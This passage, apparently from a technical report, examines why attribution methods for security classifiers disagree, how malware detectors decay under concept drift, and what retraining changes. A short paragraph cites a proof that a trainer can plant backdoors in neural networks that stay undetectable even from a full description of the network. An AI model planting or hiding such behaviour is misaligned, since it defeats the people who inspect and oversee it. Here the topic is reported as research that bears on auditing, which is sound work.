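Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. LEMNA is similar to LIME but designed for security applications.

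Having the weights helped, since the two best methods both use them, as do all the methods that gave the same answer every time. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP rely on random changes to the input, so an analyst who runs one of them twice could get two different lists. For one of the Android detectors, SHAP's top 50 features in different runs had less than 1% in common. But a method can also give the same wrong list every time, and LIME's lists were slightly more accurate than those from the plain slope.

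Integrated Gradients came first here but did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. The two groups asked different questions. Warnecke and colleagues mostly removed a feature by setting it to 0, which is also the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients. In the example with two curves, removing the feature lowers both scores by exactly 1, as the attributions imply. The attributions fail only at predicting the effect of a small change. An analyst therefore has more reason to trust Integrated Gradients about the effect of removing a feature than about the effect of slightly increasing it.

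The lists were also useful for finding faults in the detectors. Some of the top features made sense. One Android detector responded to permission to send text messages, which a well-known family of malware uses to run up charges. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which occurred in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. But the PDF detector also responded to the number of boxes in US letter size, and the vulnerability detector gave weight to semicolons and brackets. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that these features were accidents of the training data. A developer who sees them learns something about how the detector may fail elsewhere, but still cannot predict how it will classify any particular file.

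Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, also found that the methods disagree. They trained a PDF malware detector that was right 99.6% of the time and listed the ten most important features according to each of eight methods. Several methods based on slopes gave similar lists, but the lists from LIME, SHAP and a method that blanks out one feature at a time were very different. In a second test, a network had classified a sequence of ten log events as abnormal. Three methods scored the first event as the most important, and three others scored a different one highest.

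Bhusal and colleagues showed the results to one security expert for each task. The log expert was surprised that so many methods had chosen the first event, which the expert thought should not have ranked at all. The malware expert would use only the methods that put the position of images in the file at the top. This is an understandable but poor way to choose an explanation, because if the detector had learned something strange, such as the letter-size boxes, the expert would reject a faithful list for contradicting experience.

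Explanation methods still often disagreed in 2025. *Extending XReason* (2025) used data on network attacks to compare SHAP and LIME with a program that computes minimal sets of features responsible for a verdict. SHAP's rankings had an average agreement of 0.14 with the program's answers, and LIME's 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The program's answers are provably correct, but they are a debatable standard for judging the other methods because one verdict can have several minimal sets. In the four-word filter, the presence of "click" and the absence of "meeting" guarantee the verdict. So does the presence of "click", "dollar" and "visit", even if someone adds "meeting". Both sets are minimal, but they share only the word "click", so an attribution that agrees with one will partly disagree with the other. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that the methods are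 not interchangeable than that any particular one is wrong.

### Looking inside the network

An attribution does not describe the steps between input and output. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to identify those steps by working out what individual units or groups of units compute. This works perfectly when a network is built from logical units like those described above. Someone who finds the unit with three weights of 1 and a constant of −2 knows that it will stay at 0 for every future message that lacks at least one of the three words. Training rarely produces units this easy to read, and the language model in Ahmed's tests often misread even small networks.

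In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) used numbers from inside vulnerability detectors to check whether the detectors rely on the vulnerable lines of code. The detectors are *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer computes attention scores, which determine how much each piece of the text affects the processing of every other piece. Pintore and colleagues added up these scores for each line of code, and did the same with the scores from Integrated Gradients and from a version of LRP for transformers. They then compared the influential lines with the lines known to be vulnerable, dividing the number of lines in both sets by the number in at least one.

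In one example, a detector correctly flagged a function as vulnerable, but it based its prediction on lines 3 and 5 when the fault was in line 4. Harmless lines consistently influenced the predictions across several detectors and data sets. Warnecke and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with semicolons, and these results extend their finding to newer, more capable networks.

A low overlap could also mean that the explanation picked the wrong lines, since the test evaluates the detector and the explanation method together. Using three methods reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and Pintore and colleagues warn that attention scores can be unreliable. A harmless line may also be relevant, for example if it sets the size of a buffer that the next line overfills. The result is good evidence that a correct verdict doesn't imply a correct reason, but weaker evidence about what these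 detectors rely on instead.

It also leaves open how well someone who has inspected a network can predict its verdicts. To test that, researchers could have an inspector study a detector's internals and predict its verdicts on functions it has never processed, then run the detector on those functions. The inspector should have to predict more accurately than a colleague who has seen only a sample of the detector's past verdicts, because many verdicts are easy to guess.

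Even a perfect record in such a test would not rule out hidden exceptions. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that a full description of a network need not reveal behaviour that its trainer has planted in it. Their proof covers a large class of networks and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

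## Why does a classifier with fixed weights fail on new data?

Concept drift can make a classifier worse although its weights stay the same. How much harm it does depends on what has changed.

### One word and four months of mail

Suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains "click" and passes the rest. In the month its training data came from, 1,000 messages arrived, half of them spam. The word appeared in 80% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail. The table compares that month with three hypothetical later months.

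| | Spam with "click" | Legitimate with "click" | Spam without | Legitimate without | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| training month | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| "click" becomes more common | 640 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| spam becomes rarer | 80 | 180 | 20 | 720 | 200 |
| "click" stops indicating spam | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 |

When "click" becomes more common, 80% of the messages that contain it are still spam, so it is as good a sign of spam as before. The filter makes the same number of errors, but it now flags half of the legitimate mail instead of a fifth.

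Spam can become rarer without spammers or ordinary senders changing how they write. The classifier still makes 200 errors, but 69% of the messages it sends to the spam folder are now legitimate, compared with 20% in the training month.

When "click" stops indicating spam, the filter does no better than chance. Counting words would not reveal this change, because "click" still occurs in 500 messages. Detecting it requires messages with correct labels.

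The term concept drift covers all of these changes, though some researchers use it only for a change in what a feature implies. The changes are rarely so distinct in real data. Even in the month when spam became rarer, the share of "click" messages that were spam fell from 80% to 31%, although nobody's habits had changed.

### How far the average score moves

For a linear classifier, one can calculate how much a change in the data moves the scores. Take a malware detector with yes-or-no features, and let p₁ be the share of malware that has the first feature, p₂ the share that has the second, and so on. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

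mean score of malware = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + b

If the shares change and the weights don't, the constant b cancels out:

change in mean score = w₁ × (change in p₁) + w₂ × (change in p₂) + …

This is true even if the features depend on one another. Suppose that a feature with a weight of 0.8 falls from 60% of malware to 20%, and a feature with a weight of −0.5 rises from 10% to 50%. Then the mean score changes by

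0.8 × (0.2 − 0.6) + (−0.5) × (0.5 − 0.1) = −0.32 − 0.20 = −0.52

If the mean was 0.4 before the malware changed, it is now −0.12, on the harmless side of the threshold of 0. With weights of 0.1 and −0.1, the same changes would have lowered the mean by only 0.08. As with the loose electrode, the calculation requires the classifier's actual weights, not the corrected ones.

The mean score does not determine how much malware the detector catches. If all malicious files score 0.5, the detector catches them. If half of them later score 2 and the other half −1, the mean is still 0.5, but the detector misses half. The formula also doesn't extend to neural networks, where features interact.

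### Drebin after 2014

*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to Drebin, a well-known detector of Android malware. Drebin is a linear support vector machine, like Burrell's spam filter. Its features are yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it requests a certain permission, calls a certain function or contains a certain web address in its code. The researchers trained it on apps from 2014, which gave it 465,608 features, and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016.

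Drebin detected 76.4% of the malware at the start of the test, 28.8% in the 16th month, and 45.3% in the 21st. The mean score of legitimate apps hardly changed, but the mean score of malware fell steadily and was below the threshold after ten months.

To find the features responsible, Angioni and colleagues gave each one a *T-stability*:

T-stability = weight × monthly change in the feature's frequency among malware

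The monthly change is the slope of the straight line that best fits the frequencies. A large negative value means the feature is lowering the scores of malware. These are some of the features the paper lists.

| Feature | Weight | Monthly change (percentage points) | T-stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| responds when another app is installed | 0.703 | −3.2 | −0.0224 |
| contains the address www.google.com | −0.437 | +4.9 | −0.0213 |
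| responds when the user unlocks the phone | 0.803 | −2.6 | −0.0212 |
| contains a screen from a package called "feiwoone" | 1.142 | −0.9 | −0.0100 |
| uses the DES encryption method | 0.489 | −1.8 | −0.0089 |

About 100 features accounted for most of the decay, and the T-stability of the others was close to zero. Some, such as DES encryption, indicated malware but were disappearing from it. Others, such as Google's address, indicated legitimate apps but were becoming more common in malware. Angioni and colleagues attribute both trends to malware authors trying to avoid detection, although motives can't be inferred from the frequencies.

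Nobody could have identified these features from the weights alone. The screen from "feiwoone" has by far the largest weight in the table, but it did less than half as much damage as Google's address. Nobody could tell from the address's weight of −0.437 that it was about to become more common in malware. With the weights and dated malware samples, however, one can explain the decline feature by feature.

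Angioni and colleagues calculated T-stability from the 2014 training apps alone, so the dated files contained some warning. But T-stability can't serve as a long-range forecast. A feature that gains 4.9 percentage points a month would go from 0% to 100% in less than 21 months, so that trend could not have lasted through the two-year test.

Angioni and colleagues then trained new versions of the detector with limits on the weights of the 100 least stable features. When those weights had to stay between -0.2 and 0.2, the detector caught less than 70% of malware at first, then mostly between 50% and 60%, and 35.8% near the end. With a limit of 0.8 in either direction, it started at 69.4% and fell to 43.2%. The limits seem to reduce early detection somewhat but slow its decline. Part of the difference may have another cause, because the researchers also changed the training procedure somewhat,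 and a limit of 0.8 would have affected only two of the twenty unstable features they list.

### Why tests must follow the calendar

Drebin had performed much better in its original tests, which mixed apps from different periods. Suppose a new family of malware appears in June, and every file in it contains the same new web address. If researchers shuffle the year's files and train on half of them, the learner gives that address a large weight, and the detector easily catches the family's files in the other half. A detector that a company trained in May would have no feature for the address.

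In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors realistically, and confirmed that bias had inflated earlier results. *Fast & Furious* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of bias TESSERACT identified. *Temporal bias* comes from ignoring time order when splitting the data, and *spatial bias* comes from an unrealistic mix of malware and harmless files.

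When malware becomes rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, even if its weights and error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If half of the files in the test are malware, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of the files are malware, more than half of its alarms are false.

Researchers can put files in time order only approximately, because they seldom know when a piece of malware was created. Ceschin and colleagues use the date each file first reached VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The Drebin paper gives August 2010 to October 2012 as the collection period for its apps, but VirusTotal first received 48 of them in 2009 and another 37 in 2013 or 2014.

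### Training for stability

Angioni and colleagues limited the weights of features that had already begun to change. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tried to make the learner rely more on features that stay useful. They call a feature *stable* if it occurs about as often in later periods as in the training data, and *discriminative* if its frequency differs clearly between malware and harmless apps. A detector needs features that are both. The word "click" was stable but no longer discriminative in the month when it stopped indicating spam.

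The ten features that best separated malware from harmless apps in 2014 remained stable for years. They included the ability to run system commands and permission to see which other apps are running. Yet a neural network trained on the same apps kept getting worse on newer ones. It had also learned to rely on less stable features, because ordinary training favors any feature that lowers the loss on the training data as a whole, even if that feature only worked for a few months.

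Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the training data by month and add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = average over the months of (slope of the month's loss with respect to a multiplier on its scores)²

The multiplier on the scores starts at 1. If the scores suit a month well, changing the multiplier slightly would not reduce that month's loss, so the slope of the loss is zero. A detector that relies on a short-lived feature will tend to be too confident in some months and not confident enough in others. The slope in those months is not zero, so the penalty pushes the learner away from that feature.

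They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from every month until June 2025. The collection contained 308,637 harmless apps and 48,707 malicious ones. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and averaged it over the months of each year. The table also includes a version of Drebin with limits on its unstable weights, which Zheng and colleagues retested.

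| Test year | Drebin | Drebin with limits | Neural network | Network with TIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.859 | 0.928 |
| 2017 | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.815 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
| 2022 | 0.616 | 0.687 | 0.661 | 0.688 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.654 |

The later scores are worse than they look. Zheng and colleagues appear to use a version of F1 that averages the results for malicious and harmless apps. By that measure, a detector that labeled every app harmless would score about 0.46 on data with this share of malware.

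TIF helped in every year, most in the first, but the score of the network that used it still fell from 0.928 to 0.654. Limiting Drebin's weights made it perform worse until 2018 and better from 2019 on. By 2022, this linear classifier did almost exactly as well as the neural network with TIF. Not many companies could benefit from this simple change, however, because operators often retrain their detectors every year, as Zheng and colleagues note.

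New families of malware explain only part of the decline. When Zheng and colleagues tested the network only on families it had seen in training, its score still fell from 0.911 to 0.714 over ten successive periods. On new families, it fell from 0.903 to 0.658. Airpush, one of the old families, pushes advertisements to the user's phone. Its 2014 version used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours, and its developers later replaced the timer with other functions to get around restrictions in Android 8.0.

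### Letting the data decide when to retrain

Instead of retraining on a schedule, an operator can use a *drift detector*, a program that signals when the incoming data have changed. Ceschin and colleagues used one to decide when to replace a malware classifier. While the data seem normal, their system updates the classifier slightly with each new app. If the detector gives a warning, the system also starts storing the new apps. If the detector then confirms the drift, the system trains a new classifier on the stored apps alone.

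The system replaces both the classifier and the *feature extractor*, which turns an app's text into numbers. An old extractor has no suitable feature for a function name that nobody used when it was built, just as Burrell's filter had no weight for "visitor". Compared with earlier approaches, the full system raised F1 by 22.05 percentage points on Drebin's data and by 8.77 on a second collection.

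*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, August 2026) compared retraining strategies in 400 experiments. The researchers sorted the files of one Android malware family by date, divided them into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to distinguish them from files of another family. They repeated this for 20 pairs of families and four types of classifier. A static classifier learned only from the first batch, while periodic retraining produced a new classifier for every batch. In the remaining 240 experiments, one of three drift detectors triggered retraining.

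The most successful drift detector was a *one-class support vector machine*. It draws a boundary around most of the files in one batch and measures the proportion of files in later batches that fall outside it. If that proportion changes by more than a set amount, the detector reports drift. It doesn't need to know the correct category of any file.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
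| static | 0.825 | all |
| drift detector: statistical test | 0.938 | over 69% |
| drift detector: clustering | 0.948 | over 58% |
| drift detector: one-class support vector machine | 0.949 | over 65% |
| periodic | 0.967 | none |

Periodic retraining gave most of the benefit of constant retraining for about a third of the work. The order of the strategies is more reliable than the exact figures, because Berruz Chungata and colleagues had too few files for a separate tuning set. They tuned their classifiers on the test files and describe the results as an upper bound. Periodic retraining had a further advantage, since each new classifier was trained on 30 files and then tested on only the next 20 in the same batch. A company would have to wait for someone to label the 30 files.

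The static network's overall accuracy also understates how poorly it did on the changing family, because half of the test files in every batch were the same 20 files from the second family, which did not change over time. If the static network classified all 20 correctly, its accuracy on the changing family was about 65%.

Some dates are also plainly wrong. One family's earliest file is dated 1 January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale. The experiments used only malware, so they don't show how well the strategies would separate malware from harmless apps.

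A drift detector that ignores labels would miss the month in which "click" stopped indicating spam, because the word was as common as before. A drift detector that monitors the classifier's errors would detect the change, but Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that the necessary labels are usually missing for new malware. Retraining requires labels even when detecting drift does not, and it can also make correct classifications wrong.

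Training for stability can make retraining less frequent. Zheng and colleagues updated a detector whenever its F1 fell below 0.90, and training it with TIF reduced the number of updates between 2015 and 2021 from 65 to 38. They used this rule only for the experiment, since an operator can't compute F1 without the correct labels.

### Do detectors built on language models decay less?

Two groups claimed in 2026 that language models largely solve the problem. They argue that malware authors keep changing their code but still want to steal data, extort money or show advertisements, and that a language model can recognise these aims in unfamiliar code.

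*Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) runs each Android app for two minutes and gives language models the screenshots, the user's interactions and the system functions the app called. One model then uses this evidence to classify the app, without training on labelled apps. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the system's yearly accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The accuracy of CL-Malware, an older detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% to 61.50%.

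The two detectors don't seem to have been tested on the same mix of apps. Based on the published accuracy, precision and recall for the whole period, about a quarter of the apps in Moirae's test were malware, compared with about half in CL-Malware's. Moirae had higher accuracy (89.2% against 84.9%) but a lower F1. If half of its apps had been malware and its error rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been about 87%, reducing its lead from 4.3 percentage points to about 2. The difference in mix doesn't account for CL-Malware's collapse in 2021, however.

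Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write detection rules for Windows malware. The model generated 13,998 rules from suspicious behaviour recorded when malicious programs ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. The researchers kept 8,648, dropping, among others, any rule that flagged a harmless training program. Trident combines these rules with the language model's own verdict and an ordinary classifier made of decision trees. The training programs dated from September 2019 or earlier. Over the following year, the ordinary classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's remained at 0.975.

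Behaviour may change more slowly than code, but other classifiers trained on the same sandbox reports also decayed, so that can't be the whole explanation. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge keeps it from relying on accidental patterns. In an earlier collection of sandbox reports, for example, the word "Spotify" occurred in 3% of the files, all of them malware. An ordinary learner would give the word a large weight, but a language model has learned that Spotify is a music service.

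The language model may also have learned about the later malware during its own training. Gemini 3's training data extend to January 2025, more than four years after the last month of the test, so when it wrote rules from 2019 malware, it could have drawn on published descriptions of malware from 2020. Sorting the files by date does not prevent this. Zeng and colleagues have the same problem because they used recent models to judge apps from 2021 or earlier, and they report no check for it.

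To check, Saul and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 malicious programs first seen in 2026, had a model with the same cutoff date write rules from 4,307 of them, and tested the rules on the other 589. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% in the original test. This is good evidence that the model can write effective rules for malware it has never encountered.

The study by Saul and colleagues is weaker evidence about decay. They don't report any gap in time between the programs used to write the rules and those used to test them, so the rules may not have been tested on later malware. They also had no new harmless programs, so they could not measure how often the rules would raise false alarms on software from 2026. To test for decay, researchers could write rules from one month of malware that appeared after the model's cutoff date, then run the unchanged rules and model on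 malicious and harmless programs from each of the next twelve months.

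## What changes when a classifier is retrained?

Retraining usually restores much of the accuracy that a classifier loses as its data change, but it replaces the old classifier with a new one. The new classifier often uses the same features, but a feature's weight can change even when nothing about that feature has. Differences between the two lists of weights therefore often don't reflect changes in spam or malware, though a reader may assume they do.

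### Why a weight moves when its feature has not changed

Suppose a spam filter reads two words, "click" and "offer". Standardise both features and the category, and let a be the correlation of "click" with spam, b the correlation of "offer" with spam, and r the correlation between the two words. A learner that minimises the squared error gives "click" this weight:

weight of "click" = (a − r × b) / (1 − r²)

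The subtraction removes the evidence that "offer" already supplies. The table compares January with two possible versions of February.

| | a | b | r | Weight of "click" | Weight of "offer" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "offer" becomes a weaker sign of spam | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| the words occur together less often | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

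In every row, "click" on its own is as good a sign of spam as before. If "offer" becomes a weaker sign, the weight of "click" rises by half and the weight of "offer" falls to 0, even though "offer" still has a correlation of 0.3 with spam. With thousands of features, each feature's weight depends in this way on all the features that overlap with it.

To find out whether a feature's meaning has changed, it is better to examine the data than the classifier. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes a measure that gives each feature +1 if it has a significant association with malware, −1 if it has one with harmless apps, and 0 otherwise, once for the training data and once for later data. Features that keep their direction raise a stability score, and features that reverse or lose it lower the score. The score is the same for every detector that uses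 those features. However, the measure ignores how strong a significant association is. With enough messages, "offer" would get +1 in both months, even though its correlation with spam had halved.

### Two trainings on the same data

Burrell's article also describes a neural network that she trained to recognise handwritten digits. When she trained it again on the same images, its internal weights came out different.

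Random starting weights can lead to such a difference, and some of it may be only a difference in the order of the units. If two units in the same layer of a network swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of 25 units has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ such arrangements, and all of them fit the data equally well. A spam filter's weights can't be swapped this way because each belongs to a particular word, so the two trainings of Burrell's spam filter agreed to within 0.005 on the words with the largest weights.

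To interpret a change in weights, an engineer needs to train twice on the same data as a control and measure how much the weights differ. For the spam filter, a monthly change of 0.003 in the weight of "visit" would mean nothing, while a change of 0.1 would need an explanation. Comparing weights one by one is almost useless for a network trained from scratch, so it makes more sense to compare the old and new networks' classifications.

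### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Verdicts can change from one training to the next as well, even if accuracy stays the same. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call two models competitors if their error rates differ by no more than a small tolerance. *Predictive multiplicity* is the existence of competitors that disagree about individual cases. They measure it in two ways:

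- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of verdicts that could change if the owner swapped the classifier for a single competitor.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases whose verdict at least one competitor would change.

The paper's smallest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each combination. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all the cases right, but four of them get 75 right.

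| Features present | Correct | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| only the second | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| only the first | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| both | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

Bold type marks the errors. Any two of the classifiers disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every case gets a "yes" from one classifier and a "no" from another. All four are equally accurate, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

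Marx and colleagues also prove a limit:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error rate + tolerance

With only two categories, two classifiers can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it. The share of cases they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so accurate classifiers can disagree about fewer cases. In the example, the error rate is 25%, so the limit is 50%, and the discrepancy reaches it.

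Marx and colleagues looked for competitors among linear classifiers that predict who will reoffend, using COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants from the news organisation ProPublica. One competitor was only 1% less accurate than the best classifier but gave a different prediction than the best one for over 17% of the people, and the choice of classifier affected the predictions for 44%. These are worst cases, because they searched for the competitors that disagreed most, and ordinary retraining may not produce one of them. But the complexity of neural networks can't explain the disagreement, since the classifiers were linear. Using a learner that always reaches the same weights from the same data doesn't solve the problem, because slightly different data may lead it to another competitor.

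### An update that changes 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a company tests two versions of a malware detector on 10,000 files, and each is 95% accurate, with 500 errors. A *negative flip* is a file the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. The number of flips depends on how many errors the two versions share.

| Errors in common | Files they disagree on | Negative flips | Positive flips |
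| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 25 | 950 | 475 | 475 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

If the versions' errors were unrelated, they would share about 25. Accuracy is 95% in every row, so a report that gives only accuracy can't distinguish an update that changes nothing from one that makes 500 new mistakes. Accuracy depends only on the difference:

change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

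*Predictive churn* is the share of verdicts that change when a classifier is updated. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, point out that an update from 90% to 91% accuracy can have a churn of anywhere from 1% to 19%. They asked whether an engineer could predict which verdicts will change. Before any new data arrive, the engineer can train a set of models that compete with the current one and note the test cases on which the competing models disagree. Those cases often included most of the verdicts that flipped when the researchers updated a model.

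This could give a company a useful list of cases for people to review before an update, but the list may be long. If competing classifiers disagree about 44% of cases, as in COMPAS, it is not surprising that those cases include most of the flips, and many of the people on the list would see no change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also derive an upper limit on expected churn, but they assume that the old and new training data are independent samples from the same source. That assumption fits a company that has only collected more data, but not one that retrains because of concept drift.

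### Malware that an update lets back in

According to the AV-TEST Institute, about 450,000 new malicious programs appear every day. Retraining on the whole collection each time soon becomes impractical, so a company may continue from the old weights and train mainly on new files, which researchers call *continual learning*. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured how much previously detected malware classifiers miss after such updates, a problem they call *security regression*.

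They divided Android apps into three-month periods by date and updated a detector after each one. Then they ran the old and new versions on test apps from that period and all earlier ones, and calculated

negative flip rate = malicious apps caught by the old version but missed by the new one / all malicious apps in the test

One data set, ELSA, has 67,500 harmless and 7,500 malicious apps from 2017 to 2019. The other comes from the TESSERACT project and covers 2014 to 2018. The table shows results for a small neural network, averaged over the updates and five repetitions. "Penalty" means an addition to the training procedure that discourages negative flips.

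| How the detector was updated | ELSA: flip rate | ELSA: malware caught | TESSERACT: flip rate | TESSERACT: malware caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| new apps only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| new apps only, with penalty | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 3.40% | 83.9% | 2.92% | 85.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence, with penalty | 1.19% | 83.1% | 1.75% | 81.2% |
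| all apps so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

Synaptic Intelligence is a continual-learning method that estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier data and discourages changes to the important ones. It produced at least as many negative flips as training on new apps without any such protection, so keeping the weights near their old values evidently did not keep the classifications stable.

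A linear detector did worse than the network. Its formula is simple enough to write on one line, but this did not protect it against flips. With Synaptic Intelligence and a set of features that groups related system functions, its flip rate was 6.44%, which the penalty reduced to 1.87%. Part of the difference from the network may come from training, since Ghiani and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for the linear detector.

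The penalty compares the outputs of the two versions on each training app:

penalty = (1, or 1.5 if the old version was right) × ½ × (distance between the new and old outputs)²

On ELSA, the detector caught slightly less malware with the penalty and raised fewer false alarms. On TESSERACT, the penalty reduced detection much more. Out of 10,000 malicious apps, an average update with Synaptic Intelligence missed 175 that the previous version had caught, compared with 292 without the penalty. But the detector caught 8,118 of the apps with the penalty and 8,501 without it. The company would avoid 117 of these negative flips per update but miss 383 more malicious apps overall.

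One possible reason is that the formula pulls the new version towards the old one's outputs even where the old version was wrong, and only 50% more strongly where it was right. In further tests, Ghiani and colleagues found that strengthening the general pull reduced both flips and F1, while the extra pull for correct verdicts made little difference.

Training on all the apps so far was better on both data sets, since it caught the most malware and had few flips. A company that can do this has little reason to use the penalty. One that can't may be able to store a sample of old apps and mix it into each update. In tests, a larger sample cut flips by nearly half with no significant loss of performance.

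How much a flip matters also depends on a company's other defences. Antivirus programs often keep *signatures* that identify known malicious files, so they may block an exact copy of an old file even if the classifier misses it. A slightly altered copy can get past the signatures, leaving only the classifier to stop it.

### Comparing rules instead of weights

Counting flips shows how many verdicts an update changed, but not how the reasons for the classifier's verdicts changed. Decision trees are one way to examine those reasons, because each path through a tree can be written as a rule, such as "if the bytes look random and the program uses library L, it belongs to this family".

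In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained new trees on Windows malware every two months and compared their rules. They used the six largest families in a public collection and only ten of its 2,568 features. They measured a feature's importance by calculating the share of each rule's conditions that mention it, then adding up these shares over all the rules. They then tested whether the similarity between one period's importances and the previous period's was related to the change in accuracy in the following period.

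When the trees distinguished one family from another, the average correlation was 0.419, where 1 is a perfect match. It was positive for every pair of families but ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. When the trees distinguished malware from harmless programs, which is what most detectors do, the results were weak and inconsistent. One measure of change in the rules had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for one family and −0.85 for another. There were few two-month periods to compare, and 0.419 was the best result from many combinations of measures and settings, so it may be too high.

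Retraining can also change a classifier's rules without changing its verdicts. For example, two decision trees might both flag a file exactly when its bytes look random and it uses library L, but one checks the bytes first and the other checks the library first.

| | Bytes first | Library first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 1 | not random: pass | no L: pass |
| Rule 2 | random, no L: pass | L, not random: pass |
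| Rule 3 | random and L: flag | L and random: flag |
| Importance of random bytes | 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 | 0 + ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Importance of library L | 0 + ½ + ½ = 1 | 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 |

The feature importances have swapped, but both trees will give every file the same verdict. Kalný and colleagues also measured how often successive sets of rules gave the same verdict, which would show that these two trees are equivalent. An analyst who finds that the rules have changed should check whether the verdicts have changed too before looking for a cause in the malware.

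### How long an explanation lasts

The invented credit classifier from earlier in the report refused an applicant with one year at her address and one missed payment, and the firm could truthfully have written that three years at the address would have been enough. Suppose she waits two years and applies again, but the firm has since retrained the classifier, which lowered the weight for each year from 0.5 to 0.3. Her score is

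0.3 × 3 − 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.1

and the firm refuses her again. The letter was correct about the decision it explained, and she could still use it to dispute that decision. As advice, it expired when the firm installed the new weights. If a security team retrains its detector every month, an explanation that an analyst remembers from last month already describes a model no longer in use.

An old explanation may still be roughly right about the retrained model. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on a public set of transactions, some of them fraudulent. The detector was an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if it takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. Ozechi trained one version on the earliest 60% of the transactions and retrained it for each of four later periods. He took the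 five most important features in the old version's explanation of a transaction, replaced them with typical values, and measured how much the new version's score for that transaction changed.

Replacing the top five features from the old explanation changed the score by about 3%, compared with about 4% for the top five from a fresh explanation and 0.2% for five random features. The old explanation therefore kept 72% to 77% of the effect of a fresh one. The gap was present in the first period and did not grow over the next three, which suggests that it came from switching models rather than from the explanation's age. Confirming this would require retraining on the same data and checking whether the gap still appears. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the study used one data set, one explanation method and one rather poor detector, whose F1 was at most 0.27 before retraining.

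Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, found much less continuity in a collection of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They listed the 100 features with the most SHAP credit each month and compared consecutive lists, which usually had only about 18 features in common (a distance close to 0.9). The lists changed less in an older data set.

Changes in a detector's reasons may not account for all of that turnover. Haque and colleagues explained only 100 apps a month, and the apps differed from month to month. Warnecke and colleagues found that SHAP's lists can also vary a great deal between runs on the same apps. Haque and colleagues name retraining, new data and attackers as possible causes, but their comparison doesn't separate them. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) raises the same problem for medical images. If the highlighted part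 of an X-ray moves after further training, either the model or the explanation method may be responsible, and results from a single method can't settle which.

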